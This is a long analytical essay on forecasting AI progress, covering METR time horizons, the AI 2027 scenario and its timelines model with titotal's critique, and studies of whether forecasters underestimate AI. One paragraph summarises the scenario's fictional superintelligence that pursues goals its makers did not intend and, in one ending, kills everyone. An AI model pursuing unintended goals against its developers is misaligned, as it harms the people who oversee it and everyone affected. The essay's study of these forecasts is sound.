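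Naam responds to critics who say that Epoch's index may be the wrong measure to convert. The critics have a point, because the conversion has to extend well beyond the 16 hours that METR could measure reliably, with little data to support it.

Other critics suggest that Anthropic is far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google understate the frontier. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, though METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research there. Such a lead might explain why Naam's frontier ratios are about four times the ratios for the companies' own models. It can't explain the remaining factor of 33 or 41, which comes from comparing each company's models with themselves.

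The objection about impossible tasks seems stronger. METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken or confusing, but a researcher may ask an agent for something that nobody could do with the files available. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent must complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all requests. With $\beta$ at 0.84, this makes the 80% horizon about a fifth as long and the 50% horizon about two-thirds as long. Impossible requests could therefore account for much of the difference between a 13-fold gap and a 40-fold one, though nobody has shown that the true share is near 15%.

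METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. METR times outsiders who are new to the project, while OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need. If the classifier estimated times for OpenAI's own researchers, its estimates for the same work would be shorter, which would make the internal horizon look shorter.

These replies explain part of the gap, and METR's own research helps explain the rest. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automated tests do. Its time horizons are not estimates of how long an agent can work unsupervised on a company's research.

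Naam's claim about growth matters more for forecasting than the size of the gap. If internal horizons and METR's both double every 3.6 months, a 40-fold gap is a delay of about 19 months. Naam argues that the delay is getting longer, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

Four months is a short period, and the tasks probably changed during it. OpenAI reports that its researchers handed over more high-level work as agents improved. A task that takes a person three hours in October may therefore be harder for an agent than a three-hour task in June, so success rates can stall even while agents get better. To separate changes in the tasks from changes in the agents, a company would need to give every new model the same sample of old requests. Until one does, Naam has good evidence that METR's time horizons don't transfer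 to everyday research, but weaker evidence that progress there is slow.

### What a trend line can forecast

The trend line has been most useful over short periods and on similar tasks. METR measured new models throughout 2025, and growth stayed consistent with the earlier trend. Over longer periods, small differences in the assumed doubling time produce large differences in the forecast. Forecasts that use doubling times of 3.6 months and seven months differ by a factor of three after one year, nine after two and 29 after three. An error in the starting level affects forecast dates less. If the true horizon is half the measured one, every milestone arrives one doubling time later than forecast, however distant it is.

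The trend line can't show when growth will change, so *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, looked at what was causing the growth. It argued that AI companies had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning unusually fast, and that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their computing power. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year. METR's November estimate, a doubling every 3.6 months, is the same rate, so the slowdown had not begun by then, though the prediction allows another year for it.

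Hours of human work may also stop being a good measure of progress. According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Hours partly avoid this problem, because an hour means the same thing on every task. But doubling the time horizon from 100 hours to 200 may take much less improvement than doubling it from one to two.

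Cotra explains how an AI's measured time horizon could shoot up with little change in the model. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can split a month-long project into parts. If all longer projects divide into pieces of about 80 hours, an AI that reliably completes such pieces could finish a project of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Failures also accumulate across pieces. If each of five pieces has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 3%, unless something catches the failures and redoes the work. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring how long a large team would need instead.

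Trend lines had also been useful for ruling out some developments in the near term. When the best models could only complete tasks that take people a few minutes, even a rough forecast was enough to show that they would not run a research laboratory within a year. In March 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of the year. Cotra thought three to five years was much more likely but, for the first time, could find no solid trend that ruled out an earlier date.

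## AI 2027, a dated scenario graded against events

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI research might be automated in 2027. It came out almost a year before Cotra found no trend that ruled out such an early date. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is the blogger who reviewed Cotra's biological anchors. Their co-writer Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that plenty of people talked about an AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked out what one would look like. The five writers started with the months up to mid-2025 and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and repeated the process.

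In the story, AI agents that can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet appear in mid-2025, but they are unreliable and few people use them. By the end of that year, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a model that is especially good at helping with AI research. AI automates much of coding in early 2026, and China brings its AI projects together a few months later. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and, by the end of the year, a superintelligence with goals its makers didn't intend. In one ending the companies race on and AI kills everyone, and in the other they slow down and people survive.

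### How the model turned a trend into a date

The timelines model behind the scenario (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025, *Timelines Forecast*) forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the AI per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

One version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizon. It starts from 15 minutes, the length of the longest tasks that the best public AI model of March 2025 could complete 80% of the time, and assumes that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or 20,000 hours, on METR's kind of task. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes about 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, which would be in 2031.

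Lifland gave this steady growth a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. If the first doubling takes $T_0$ and each later one is shorter by a fraction $\alpha$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t_n=T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}.$$

With $T_0$ at 4.5 months and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the same 16.3 doublings take 37 months and end in spring 2028. The model then adds about four months for making the system fast and cheap, subtracts about one because companies have better models than they release, and shortens the whole timeline to allow for AI's growing help with research. Lifland's inputs gave a median of August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

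The version Lifland preferred starts when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench's machine learning tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and real work. Lifland allowed 18 months for longer tasks, three for larger codebases, six for working without automatic feedback and about 15 for the rest, all at the 2024 rate of progress. These estimates gave a median of December 2028. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch used their own estimates and got 2032.

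The scenario's date did not come from any of these simulations. One of the writers later recalled that the group set AGI in 2027 because that was the writer's own median forecast at the time, supported by a very crude precursor of the RE-Bench version. The published model is therefore better evidence that the date was defensible than that anyone had derived it.

### Why the story ran ahead of its writers' medians

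When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. The scenario needed a specific date, and they chose 2027, which both still considered one of the most likely single years.

Giving every step in a scenario its most likely length makes the scenario faster than the median forecast. Suppose a forecast has five steps in a row, each with a median of six months and an 80% interval from about two months to 17. If the possible lengths follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that can't go below zero, the most likely length of each step is about three months. A scenario using those lengths takes 16 months, but the median for the whole sequence is about three years.

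The scenario includes some events that weren't the most likely next step. In the comments on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), one of the scenario's writers points out that a scenario built only from the most likely steps might never include a breakthrough, because no particular breakthrough is likely in any particular month. The group thought that some would probably happen before the superhuman coder, so they chose the most plausible ones and found places for them in the timeline. The dates are therefore partly storytelling choices, and a grader shouldn't treat each one as a separate median forecast.

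### titotal's critique and the reply

The most detailed criticism of the model came from titotal (2025), a computational physicist who read the code and objected to nearly every part of it. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* concentrates on the accelerating curve. As $n$ grows, the formula above approaches $T_0/\alpha$, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at the end of 2028, on the same day whether AI starts with a horizon of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

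The group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) argues that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the nanosecond example well. The reply also defends the infinite horizon on the grounds that METR measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its horizon.

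Neither argument establishes how fast the doublings should shorten, and the forecast depends heavily on that rate. With $\alpha$ at 5% instead of 10%, Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 51 months, and at 15% they take 28 months. The original model fixed $\alpha$ at 10% in every accelerating run. Lifland later estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without checking what his estimates implied for the curve, and concluded that the curve speeds up too much at short horizons.

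titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied far too much acceleration since 2022. The cause turned out to be a bug. AI's help with research was supposed to speed up progress by a factor of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but the code used 3.06. Correcting this moved the median by nine months. All the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted, together with a few of the group's own, moved Lifland's median on the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The group paid each critic $500.

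The writers argue that a 30% chance still makes 2027 a serious possibility, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Both points seem right. But the model's probability for 2027 fell by almost half once someone checked the code, so it was always weak support for that year.

titotal's more lasting objection is that METR's data couldn't tell the candidate curves apart. The critique draws six of them, each with a plausible story, and they put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to never. Events have since eliminated the fastest. One was the model's own accelerating curve with the median inputs of Lifland's co-author, Nikola Jurkovic, which reached about 250 hours in mid-2026. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview that spring was 3.1 hours.

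The slower curves are still hard to tell apart. Thirteen months after March 2025, the horizon would be 1.9 hours if it doubled every 4.5 months, and 2.4 hours if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Neither figure includes AI's help with research. The measured horizon was 3.1 hours, so it grew slightly faster than either curve. The half-hour difference between the curves is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's measurements.

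### The pace multiplier

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. For each quantity, it estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario has the leading AI company worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, or at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

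| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The group put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58% to 66%, while counting each of the 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven had all been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have to average about 53% to produce a mean of 75%.

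The group preferred to average by category because it can measure capabilities directly and sees no reason to give computing power almost half the weight. Averaging this way made its own forecast look worse, which is some evidence that the group didn't choose the method to favor itself.

The grade for a single quantity can depend on which forecast curve it is compared with. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had shown publicly. That curve came from separate code with another bug, which made the horizon rise too steeply in 2025.

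Outsiders disagreed about the grades too. In October 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found the scenario only about a month late. It accepted an 82% score on SWE-bench Verified that Anthropic had obtained by running many attempts and choosing among them. A commenter replied that the method might not count, and that even if it did, progress was at least a third slower than predicted.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder would arrive around March 2028, a year later than in the scenario. But that date falls in what was Kokotajlo's median year and is two years before Lifland's median.

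The worst result was for labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. The blog Second Thoughts noted that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted pace, and argued that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres instead of real-world usefulness. The AI Futures Project said it had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published an experiment on the question. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year. Much of the miss therefore came from misjudging uplift at the time of the forecast.

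By July the group's preliminary figure had risen to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included. Some of the rise was real, since AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario's. But the group had also dropped older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the February and August figures don't measure quite the same thing.

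The August review found that the scenario had predicted coding in early 2026 well but the middle of the year poorly. China had not merged its AI projects, and AI companies had not reached the level of security that the scenario gives OpenBrain. The largest numerical miss was on public concern, which had not increased in the survey the group had chosen to track.

### The tracker of 53 predictions

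An AI consultant in Hamburg with no connection to the writers has been tracking 53 of the scenario's predictions. AI agents collect evidence every week, and the consultant approves each change of status. By spring 2026, the tracker listed 14 predictions as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 had only early evidence, and nine weren't yet testable.

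The consultant's main finding is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. In the scenario, the model Agent-2 becomes a dangerous hacker in early 2027. In spring 2026, about a year earlier, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws on its own. Conflict between AI companies and the US Defense Department also came sooner than in the scenario.

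Three early predictions and four late ones are too few to establish a pattern. The distinction between risks and capabilities is also doubtful here, because finding software flaws is itself a capability. A simpler reading is that AI improved unevenly, with hacking among the skills that improved fastest. Uneven progress still matters for anyone preparing safeguards, because the capability that causes harm can arrive ahead of the scenario's dates even if progress is behind them on average.

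### Forecasts that lengthened and then shortened

The writers kept revising their forecasts while other people graded the old ones. The milestones in the table differ slightly. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. AI reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI.

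| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

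The spring revision came partly from new data and partly from judgment. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had new measurements from METR, and Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also cut the time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one, a judgment he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that second change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

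By August the group had stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knew which horizon would be long enough. Its new favourite method extends coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20 times. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

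$$5\times\log_2 19\approx 21\text{ months}$$

and gives May 2028. A third method extended AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave almost the same date.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three. The group tried not to look at results while choosing inputs but acknowledged that existing views might have influenced the numbers. The same calculation gives November 2027 if the uplift doubles every 3.6 months, as the group's reading of Anthropic's staff surveys suggested.

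### November 2026

Three months later the group abandoned those dates. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, the chance of a multiplier that high by November was less than 4%.

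All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The pace multiplier of 1.7 was five months ahead of the scenario, whereas progress had been behind schedule in every earlier grading.

Both results can be true because a benchmark score reflects all the progress made since the scenario came out, while a research multiplier describes how fast progress is happening now. If research speeds up, the multiplier rises first and the scores follow. AI 2027 also assumed that AI would have to be close to a superhuman coder before it sped up research this much. Less capable AI may be more useful in a laboratory than the writers assumed. The group explored several explanations for its error and reached no firm conclusion.

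The comparison also mixes companies and kinds of evidence. The benchmark grades come from public models, but the multiplier is an estimate for one company's internal work. That estimate is also uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to three times. At 1.3, AI's share would be a factor of about 1.2. Because the scenario already has AI making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, the scenario's five-month deficit would probably disappear.

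The group used several methods to turn the new estimate into a date. Extrapolating the recent growth in AI's research taste (its judgment about which experiments are worth running) gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the labour uplift reported by staff gave mid-2028. The group also took its August model and kept only the simulated futures in which the multiplier had reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027.

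That last result deserves the least weight, because fewer than 40 in a thousand of Kokotajlo's simulated futures would pass the filter, and those would have the most extreme inputs. If the model is wrong about how AI's abilities translate into faster research, those futures reached a multiplier of 1.7 for the wrong reasons, and their later dates aren't informative. When the group also required the multiplier to have been only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

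Other people shortened their forecasts in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many others remain sceptical. Since most of those who changed their minds were responding to the same METR report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond that report.

### What the revisions say about the model

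A forecaster who uses new evidence properly will revise often, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the revisions. Kokotajlo's median moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026, so there was no obvious drift he should have corrected in advance. The moves were also small compared with the stated uncertainty. His medians have ranged from 2027 to late 2029, while Lifland's first 80% interval for the time-horizon version covered 14 years.

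The 4% is more damaging because the effect of AI on research speed is the quantity that the model exists to predict, and the forecast was less than three months old. A single miss of this kind could still be bad luck, since anyone who makes ten independent forecasts has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one 4% event. But such narrow distributions so soon before the outcome suggest that the group allowed for uncertainty in its inputs and too little for the possibility that the model itself was wrong. In August Lifland adjusted his personal forecast for unknown mistakes in the model, but he moved it to later dates, and METR's estimate then pointed towards earlier ones.

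The group could discover this only because it had published probabilities, code and a way of comparing them with events. A vaguer forecast of rapid progress would have looked correct in November. For planning, though, the model has been more useful for showing which measurements should change a forecast than for predicting the date. A safeguard timed to the latest median would have needed a new deadline three times in 2026.

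## Which forecasts get counted, and whether the pattern of error is real

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and found that progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario had predicted. Todd reviewed much the same period and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. They graded different forecasts, and any verdict on forecasters depends heavily on which forecasts the reviewer chooses.

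### A record with nothing left out

The State of AI Report (2026) provides one of the few complete forecasting records. Each annual edition ends with roughly ten predictions for the next twelve months, which are never edited after publication and are all graded a year later. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed.

The State of AI Report says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, but chips only became central to US export controls by 2022. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model, which also happened after the deadline. Its worst recent miss was about direction, as it predicted a decline in humanoid robot investment that didn't happen.

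Much of this apparent evidence against Todd comes from the format of the list. A prediction that something will happen within a year is wrong only if it doesn't happen in time. If it happens in two months, the prediction counts as a hit. The grading also leaves out developments that the forecasters didn't think to predict. A list like this can therefore easily show that they expected too much, but hardly ever that they expected too little.

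The hit rate is also hard to interpret because the authors don't state probabilities. If they thought each prediction had a one-in-three chance, they should have expected 23 hits, so they were too cautious. If they were 80% sure of each, they should have expected 55, so they were badly overconfident. Someone who bet against all 69 predictions, exactly as worded, would have won 36 times, slightly more often than the authors were right. As they point out, though, most of the predictions were about unusual events, and betting against unusual events usually wins.

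### Dates from company leaders

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs only the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of its 11 predictions had come due, and one had come true: that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

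Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If Amodei meant his own company, the forecast took at most 18 months to come true instead of six, which fits Todd's estimate of how late such forecasts are. If he meant all the world's code, nobody has good enough data to grade it.

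The Ledger correctly records that the forecast missed its date. But a tally of hits and misses counts this miss the same as Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, which still hadn't come true five years later.

One way to compare forecasts is to divide the actual wait by the expected wait. What Amodei forecast took up to three times as long as he allowed. In summer 2025, LEAP's experts expected FrontierMath scores to take more than five years to reach 75%, but the scores took less than a quarter of that time. The comparison favours Amodei, but it rests on only one famous claim and one famous question. His larger claim, that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, does not reach its deadline until the end of 2027.

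### How unbiased forecasts come to look biased

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 40 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within two years. If the yearly chance stays constant, the median date for each milestone is about 13 years away. Suppose also that the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so four of the 40 arrive in that time.

A reviewer who looks for forecasts already proved wrong will find those four, whose median dates were each at least 11 years too late. None of the other 36 median dates can prove too early for another 11 years, so the reviewer reports that every error was a huge underestimate of progress. The correct check uses all 40 milestones. The forecaster expected 40 × 10% = 4 of them to arrive, and four did.

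The 2054 forecast for a famous mathematical problem has this weakness. People could grade it in 2026 only because the problem was solved earlier than forecast. The researchers' median roughly implied a 4% chance of a solution within 21 months, but AI Impacts has asked about 39 tasks. If each task independently had the same 4% chance, the chance of at least one arriving that early would be about 80%. The miss is still some evidence that researchers expected too little progress, but much weaker evidence than the 28-year gap suggests.

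LEAP's forecasts for 2030 can also be proved too low before that year ends, but not too high. The experts' FrontierMath forecast has already proved too low. They also forecast that self-driving cars would provide 20% of US rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024, and no one can show that this is too high until 2031.

The way researchers build benchmarks also makes forecasters appear to underestimate AI progress. Researchers choose tasks that current models fail, including some that no developer has worked on yet. Developers can often make quick gains on these neglected tasks, so scores on a new benchmark tend to rise faster than AI improves in general. Once models saturate the benchmark, researchers replace it with a harder one, and scores start near zero again. A forecaster who judged AI's overall progress correctly could therefore underestimate scores on one benchmark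 after another.

Question writers follow the news, so they often ask about fields where something has just happened and rarely ask whether a score that hasn't moved for three years will stay where it is. If a burst of progress continues, forecasters who expected a return to the usual rate will have predicted too little. If it fades, those who extrapolated from it will have predicted too much. Since late 2024 the bursts in mathematics and programming have continued, and forecasters have answered many questions about both fields.

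People also retell large misses more than ordinary successes. In 2016, the first AI Impacts survey asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, judged their dates about right overall. The same series of surveys produced the 2054 date. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that trend lines had also long suggested AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and this seems to be roughly on schedule. Neither success features much in arguments about whether anyone can forecast AI, whereas writers repeat the misses from one article to the next. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites Todd's list as evidence that forecasting breaks down on AI, so someone who reads both sees the same errors twice.

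Forecasters who were badly wrong can also stop writing about AI, which hides their errors. The hidden errors could be underestimates, such as an announcement in early 2025 that AI had stalled, or overestimates, such as a promise of AGI by 2024, so it isn't clear which way this biases the record.

An archive avoids this problem. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) extracted 14,035 predictions from the technology forum Hacker News, going back to 2008, and graded the 5,807 that had come due. About 41% came true cleanly, not far from the State of AI Report's 48%. The predictions cover every subject, so the overall rate can't show whether people underestimate AI, but someone could run the same test on the AI predictions alone.

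### One surprise counted many times

Ten misses sound like a pattern, but they may all have one cause. Suppose $n$ forecasts have errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two errors is $\rho$. For estimating the average bias, they are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. If $\rho$ is 0.9, ten forecasts are worth 1.1. If it is 0.5, they are worth 1.8, and even a thousand would be worth less than two.

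Most of Todd's examples probably share a cause. People who expected the faster progress of 2024 to fade were wrong about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon. The misses on MATH and MMLU in 2022 had a different cause, the improvement of large language models. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in a co-written article that this progress surprised machine learning researchers, superforecasters and nearly everyone else in 2022 and 2023.

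If the record since 2021 consists only of those two surprises, it is weak evidence of the direction of forecasters' bias, because unbiased forecasters would have underestimated progress both times in one case out of four.

### Errors in the questions

Some apparent misses come from how people word a question or report its answers. LEAP gave its panelists a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each came closest to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the 23% as the probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected its report after readers objected.

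A predicted share of votes can be very different from a probability. Two experts might both answer 23% for the rapid scenario. One might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose it and 49% will choose the moderate one, which would give the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote. The other might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will.

A scenario can also come closest to reality without happening. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer. If AI did only half of what the scenario describes, panelists might still choose it because the other two fitted worse. The experts' 23% is the probability they gave to the rapid scenario being the closest of the three, so anyone who treats it in 2031 as the probability of rapid progress itself will misjudge their forecast.

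Some forecasts can't be graded. The 2025 AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. Epoch AI couldn't grade the answers because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025. Which forecasts can be graded therefore depends partly on what AI companies keep measuring.

### A million resolved questions

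A large enough sample avoids the need to argue from hand-picked examples. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues analysed about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus (PNAS, 2026; preprint titled *The knowability of the future*). Across twelve subject areas, these platforms were well calibrated overall.

That average, from the largest sample available, combines errors in opposite directions. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of those involving elections, according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language news report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026).

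This doesn't refute Todd, because technology covers far more than AI, and many of these questions probably ask whether something new will happen by a deadline. Forecasters tend to overestimate the probability of such events when the deadline is far away. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that probabilities on Manifold were about eight percentage points too high early in a question's life, six at the midpoint and one near the end. The same tendency could explain why the State of AI Report and company leaders so often named dates that were too early.

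One election can settle many contracts at once, so a million questions are not a million independent tests. Decker (2026) also points out in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative.

A smaller study by Open Philanthropy is more useful for AI because it covers forecasts of several kinds of quantity from one tournament, a Metaculus contest on AI progress with cash prizes. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures based on research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. If they were simply too sceptical about AI, all of these forecasts should have been too low.

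### The underestimation that remains

The table limits selection by counting every benchmark in contests whose organisers fixed the questions in advance. It covers four sets of forecasts, using each group's median. It leaves out LEAP because most of its deadlines haven't passed.

| Forecasts | Benchmarks | Forecasts that were too low |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for 2022 | 4 | 3 |
| Steinhardt, for 2023 | 2 | 1 |
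| XPT experts | 3 | 3 |
| AI Digest readers, for 2025 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

If the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, at least 11 of 14 would be too low about 3% of the time. But with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the 14 forecasts provide less evidence than two independent ones would. Two of the 11 forecasts that were too low, on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, were almost exactly right.

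The size of the misses is stronger evidence than their direction. Scores in 2022 were far above the 90% intervals of Hypermind's forecasters, and the MMLU score was far above its interval again in 2023. If a group is well calibrated, results should land above such an interval only about one time in 20. Even if the misses in both years had the same cause, the forecasters had a year to learn from the first ones.

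Some forecasters have underestimated AI, but the evidence does not show that almost everyone does. Forecasters with little specialist knowledge set their benchmark forecasts too low and gave too little probability to high scores. People who followed the field closely did much better in 2023 and 2025. Revenue forecasts were often too low as well. But the 2025 survey's respondents overestimated public concern, and *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in 2025.

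A 2026 forecast about mathematics is harder to dismiss. Alexander reports that in the summer, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The deadline was only months away, so this forecast doesn't have the weakness of the 2054 date. But it concerns a single question, and people remember it because of how it turned out.

LEAP will soon provide a better test, because all its forecasts for the end of 2026, including the uninteresting ones, resolve on the same day. A grader should group the forecasts by likely cause before looking at the results, so that one surprise in mathematics doesn't count five times. The AI Impacts survey could also be graded properly now, by adding up the probabilities that researchers gave to each task becoming feasible by the end of 2026 and comparing the total with the number of tasks that had become feasible.

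Individual forecasters can also write questions that expose errors in both directions. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra chose five areas for 2026, such as logistics and game design, and named two tasks in each. Cotra gave AI roughly an 80% chance of completing the easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance of completing the harder one. If those probabilities are right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. If the tasks are also independent, AI would complete three or more of the harder ones only about 6% of the time, so that result would suggest that Cotra had expected too little progress.

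### AI systems as forecasters

AI forecasting systems could make such tests much easier to run. A researcher can ask one system thousands of questions on the same day, including questions too boring to attract human forecasters, and keep every answer.

AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on standard questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different set of questions.

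Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* argues that sports databases and climate records are enough to answer some of the questions that supposedly require judgment. The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while newer AI systems keep getting fresh attempts. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections matter for questions about AI progress because there are few long records to look up and a system that copies a market also copies its mistakes.

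So far, AI forecasters seem to have made much the same errors about AI as people have, including the 5% forecast on a Millennium problem. They learn largely from what people have written, so the shared errors aren't surprising, and their agreement with human forecasters is less reassuring. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't accept that forecasting works worse on AI than on other subjects.

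Planners also need answers to conditional questions, such as how much AI progress would slow if a country lost access to advanced chips. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts expected gradual improvement. The institute is using *Freeciv* to study questions about cause and effect, because in this strategy game researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

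Researchers could also take questions about AI progress in 2025 and 2026 that have already resolved, give them to a model whose training data end in 2024, and grade its forecasts immediately. They would have to make sure no later information had leaked in. This method could produce thousands of graded forecasts in a day and show which habits of reasoning lead to errors. It would be less useful for measuring bias, because the forecasts would all depend on the same few surprises.

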